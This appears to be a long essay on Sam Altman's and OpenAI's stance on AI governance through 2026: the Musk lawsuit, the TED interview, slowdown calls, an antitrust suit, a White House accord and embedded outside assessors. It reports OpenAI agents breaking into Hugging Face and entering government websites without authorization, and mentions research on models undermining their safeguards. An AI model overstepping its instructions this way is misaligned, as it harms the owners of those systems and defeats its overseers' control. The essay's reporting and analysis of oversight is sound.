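Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman off the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he couldn't have control.

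The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors, whose role was advisory, took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury therefore never decided whether the restructuring had betrayed a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that it also didn't reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The finding weakens Musk's story that Altman acted behind his back, since OpenAI argued that the deadline had passed because Musk had known of the plans for years. It doesn't address the former employees' objections. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, as Gulf News reported in *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, though the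 judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

### "For no one to have the ring"

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", came out on 6 April 2026, six weeks before the verdict. They drew on documents by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Dario Amodei, who left to start Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them describing the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They acknowledged that there was no smoking gun. Sutskever and Amodei both went on to run competing companies, but they wrote the documents while still at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious. He also thought Altman's account of the break with Musk was more accurate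 than Musk's.

The reporters asked Altman whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, a question close to the one from TED. He had once clearly said yes, but this time he said that a lot of businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that it did require "a heightened level of integrity" and that he felt the responsibility every day.

The reporters also described a pact Altman made when he became chief executive, in which he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact. Altman disputed the reporters' account that it was a condition of his getting the title, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic". The board, which was supposed to have the power to remove Altman, was alarmed when it found out.

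On 10 April 2026, nearly a year after the TED interview, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. Altman responded with a blog post admitting that he was "conflict-averse" and had handled the conflict with the old board badly, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. He also used Musk's metaphor, writing that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation that the ring was not AGI itself but the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control it. His solution was to share the technology widely, keep democratic systems in charge, and "for no one to have the ring".

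This is a much better answer than the one he gave in Vancouver, where he treated the charge as a question about his character and asked for examples. A year later he described a temptation that affects anyone in his position, however decent. He made the same point under oath in May. According to AP, he testified that OpenAI was founded partly because of the belief that nobody should control AGI alone, even with the best intentions. If so, his core values could not settle the matter. But in court he had Musk in mind, and although the post expressed pride in having resisted Musk's demand for control, it didn't say who should resist Altman.

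*Our principles* (2026), which Altman published on 26 April, makes the commitment more formal. OpenAI's first principle is to resist the concentration of power, and it requires key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by the laboratories alone. OpenAI says it may give people less freedom in some periods for the sake of safety. It welcomes "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promises to explain any change to the principles, but names nobody outside the company who could refuse one. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that OpenAI had spent years lobbying against the laws that would have given the public a say.

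In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Formally, he doesn't decide alone, because a board oversees him and can dismiss him, as it did once before the dismissal was reversed five days later.

Altman used to have more definite proposals. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* recounts that by 2023 he was instead proposing that governments and international institutions write a document to bind the developers. Under either plan, others could in principle have overruled him. He mentioned neither when Anderson read him the question from o1-pro, and neither is in the 2026 principles.

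## Who should set the rules and whether development could be slowed

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts to audit compliance. When Anderson asked in the TED interview whether he still believed in the agency, Altman said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it "quite the right policy proposal".

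Altman still wanted very advanced models to undergo external safety tests, so that people would know when they were close to "danger zones". He suggested that the companies themselves might work out the framework. When Anderson tried to move on, Altman returned to the subject, calling for rigorous testing and a system in which "we all get to understand what's being released in the world".

A licensing agency can refuse a license, whereas a tester can only report results. Altman didn't say who would choose the testers, whether a company would have to let them in, or what would happen after a bad result. He also didn't say what he had learned about government. Mowshowitz appreciated that Altman was open about changing his mind but doubted the reason he gave. Simple self-interest also explains the change poorly, since critics in 2023 had complained that licenses would protect OpenAI from smaller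 competitors.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, made a reasonable case against such an agency in August 2026, in an argument with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that the constraints would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt them. The length of the queues would depend on how well the agency was staffed. The point about China is harder to answer, but it applies to any rule that slows companies down, including a requirement to do the testing Altman still wanted.

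On 8 May 2025, four weeks after the interview, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He asked instead for a single, light federal framework. His position had moved further than he suggested in the interview, when he called an approval requirement "not quite the right policy proposal."

OpenAI was already doing some external testing voluntarily. It says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. According to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), o3 was tested by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and the outside groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI therefore did not dispute the principle Altman defended on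 stage. The open questions were whether testers got enough time, which the Financial Times' anonymous sources denied, and whether anyone could insist on it.

### Inevitability and the race

Altman had told Anderson earlier that fear of AI was "totally rational" and that he understood people who wished AI were developing more slowly. But he said it would happen regardless, because it was "like a discovery of fundamental physics that the world now knows about". He said society would work out how to use AI well after "some big mistakes along the way", and that people who held back out of fear would fall behind those who didn't.

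Near the end, Anderson raised the opposing view from Tristan Harris's talk that week. In Anderson's summary, the heads of AI companies all believe advanced AI is inevitable, so each concludes that their company must try to win the race as responsibly as it can, and this shared belief is the danger. Harris had distinguished between what is inevitable and what is very hard to prevent. He asked whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if nobody on Earth wanted it, and cited the treaties on nuclear testing and the ozone layer as cases where countries had held back.

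The comparison with physics favors Harris's argument. For decades, governments have restricted what people build with nuclear physics, even though nobody can undo a discovery. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, how soon it arrives depends on decisions about money and chips, and OpenAI was short of chips.

Anderson called the race "a problem of collective belief", which assumes that companies would slow down if they expected their rivals to do the same. It is unclear whether they would. If two companies would each rather go slowly together than race, but would rather race than be the only one going slowly, each will do what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise could be enough to slow them both. But if a company would race even against a slow rival, because the lead is worth so much, changing what people believe achieves little. Slowing down would then require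 someone able to check on the companies and punish cheating.

Anderson asked whether Altman and his peers thought this development was inevitable, and whether they could agree to slow down a bit. Altman answered that companies slow down all the time, pausing projects, delaying releases or holding back certain capabilities because something isn't safe enough or doesn't work. He said that most of the companies talked to each other, "with one exception" that he didn't name, and that all of them cared a lot about safety. He said the picture of a "crazy race" was a caricature.

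This was true, but it didn't answer Anderson's question. He had asked about rivals slowing down together because the change was too disruptive for society, even if every product worked, whereas holding back a faulty product is a decision about that product alone. Talking to each other isn't the same as slowing down together, and it carries a legal risk Altman didn't mention. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety testing and shared information could make a catastrophe less likely, but that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from them even when the benefit is clear.

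Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the question, that Anderson seemed to want a slowdown for its own sake. He thought companies could take far more responsibility and listen to the public more without slowing down.

### A small summit or hundreds of millions of users

Anderson then proposed a summit where a small group of the best ethicists and technologists would meet Altman and his peers and try to agree on safety limits for the whole world. He asked whether Altman would attend and urge his colleagues to come. Mowshowitz heard Altman say "of course", though the words are missing from The Singju Post's transcript. But Altman said he was much more interested in what "our hundreds of millions of users want as a whole". He said that small elite summits had decided too much in the past, and that AI could now talk to everybody on Earth and learn what they valued.

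Altman's example was the new image generator. OpenAI had loosened its limits on what he called speech harms, such as violent pictures or ones that reinforce a stereotype. He said the "elites in the room" had wanted tighter limits than users did and couldn't point to any real-world harm. He was proud of the change. Mowshowitz agreed with it, but took the example as a sign that Altman was thinking about everyday safety rather than catastrophe.

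Anderson objected that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have long had unintended consequences. Altman replied that the same was true of a hundred people in a room. Anderson said that the larger group doesn't necessarily see where the next step leads. Altman hoped that AI would help by making people wiser. It would leave users in control, but ask whether they had considered someone else's perspective or the effect on other people.

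Mowshowitz called it absurd to describe an attempt to solve an extremely difficult technical problem as privileged people imposing their preferences. He also objected that a sufficiently capable adviser, or whoever directed it, would in effect be making the decisions. An adviser chooses which perspectives to mention and in what order. If one company's adviser does this in hundreds of millions of conversations, a slight bias could decide a close question without any user noticing. The company would also have a stake in many of the answers.

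The first objection is strong, though it doesn't apply to everything Altman said. How violent an image a model should be allowed to draw is largely a question of taste and tolerance, and asking a large number of people is a sensible way to settle it. Even with images, though, a majority may be happy with a stereotype about a minority, so majority opinion can't be the only consideration.

Voting can't settle whether a model would evade its safeguards, because that is a question of fact. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), researchers want to know whether training rewards a model for undermining the controls on it, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. To find out, they need training data and earlier versions of the model. A billion users who have seen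 neither can't answer these questions, even if a chatbot makes them wiser.

The public has a part in the second case, because experts can estimate a risk but have no special right to decide how much of it everyone else should bear. Anderson's summit is weak on this point too, since nobody would have elected his ethicists. But Altman's users are a poor substitute for the public, because they had all chosen to use his product, unlike most of the world.

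OpenAI has asked the public for its views, but on a much smaller scale than Altman described. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In August 2025, four months after the interview, it published a survey in which more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible answers to contentious prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed the document to address some of the differences.

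A thousand people can be enough if they are a fair sample. The greater limit is that OpenAI wrote the questions and chose which disagreements to act on, so it was only consulting the participants. The questions were about how a chatbot should answer, much like the dispute over images. OpenAI did not ask how fast it should build more powerful models.

### The call for a slowdown in 2026

Employees of the AI companies took up that question in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes them as saying that society "may need the option to buy time", which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. They wanted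 the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the race Harris described.

Altman changed his position in September, when he told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with rivals, though it was unclear whether all of them would agree. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, relays this from a Bloomberg report and also cites Altman's 11 September interview with Fortune. In that interview, Altman said that OpenAI couldn't "push much further on capabilities" without progress on understanding its models and making them follow human intentions. He also said a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Anderson's red button had carried the same risk, but Altman had declined to connect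 it with his work.

Fortune's editor asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, and mentioned private discussions that he wouldn't announce in advance. This group would be much smaller than the one Anderson had proposed, and would leave out the ethicists. His answer suggests that his objection to elite summits was never firm, or that the summer's break-ins had outweighed it.

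The next day, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, with desks, badges and company laptops, and the right to publish their findings. He also wanted Washington to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that he said the change would have a cost but be worth it.

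### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on the leaders' public statements of 12 September and also cites the July statement.

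Several executives agreeing with an essay on the same day doesn't show that they settled on any terms. Altman's remark about private discussions could help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the discussions were about. Three months earlier, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a pause that the companies could verify.

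The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On this view, the delays Altman described at TED are legal, but the agreement Anderson wanted would be illegal without government backing. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. The European Union couldn't easily grant a waiver because, as Constantin points out, it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

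### Pauses and a voluntary accord

OpenAI did slow down on its own that month. It paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Both decisions illustrate Altman's claim in Vancouver better than the example he gave there, which was about loosening a restriction, although the training pause came after agents had already gained access to other people's computers.

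The following day, six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its voluntary steps, which include stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

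Altman had suggested something similar at TED, where he said that the companies might put together the right framework themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

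The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now promised to hire an auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

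### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI took two months to turn Altman's pledge on evaluators into agreements. In September it published principles for outside assessors, including that a company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company.

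Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models undermine their safeguards. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

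This goes well beyond the testing of o3, when testers examined a model that was about to be released. The new assessors can look at training and internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

It is still much less than an employee's access. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values such conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

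Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. In return, Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how a removal affects its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers will at least know where information is missing.

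OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but Altman had promised to match Anthropic, not to run a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded it did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September.

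Altman's view on the pace of development has changed a great deal since he called the race a caricature. His view on who should have the final say has hardly changed since the TED interview. He wanted outsiders to test the models, and they now do so more thoroughly, but on terms they negotiate with OpenAI. These assessors can publish a report, but they lack the power to take away the company's license, which the agency Altman described to the Senate in 2023 would have had.
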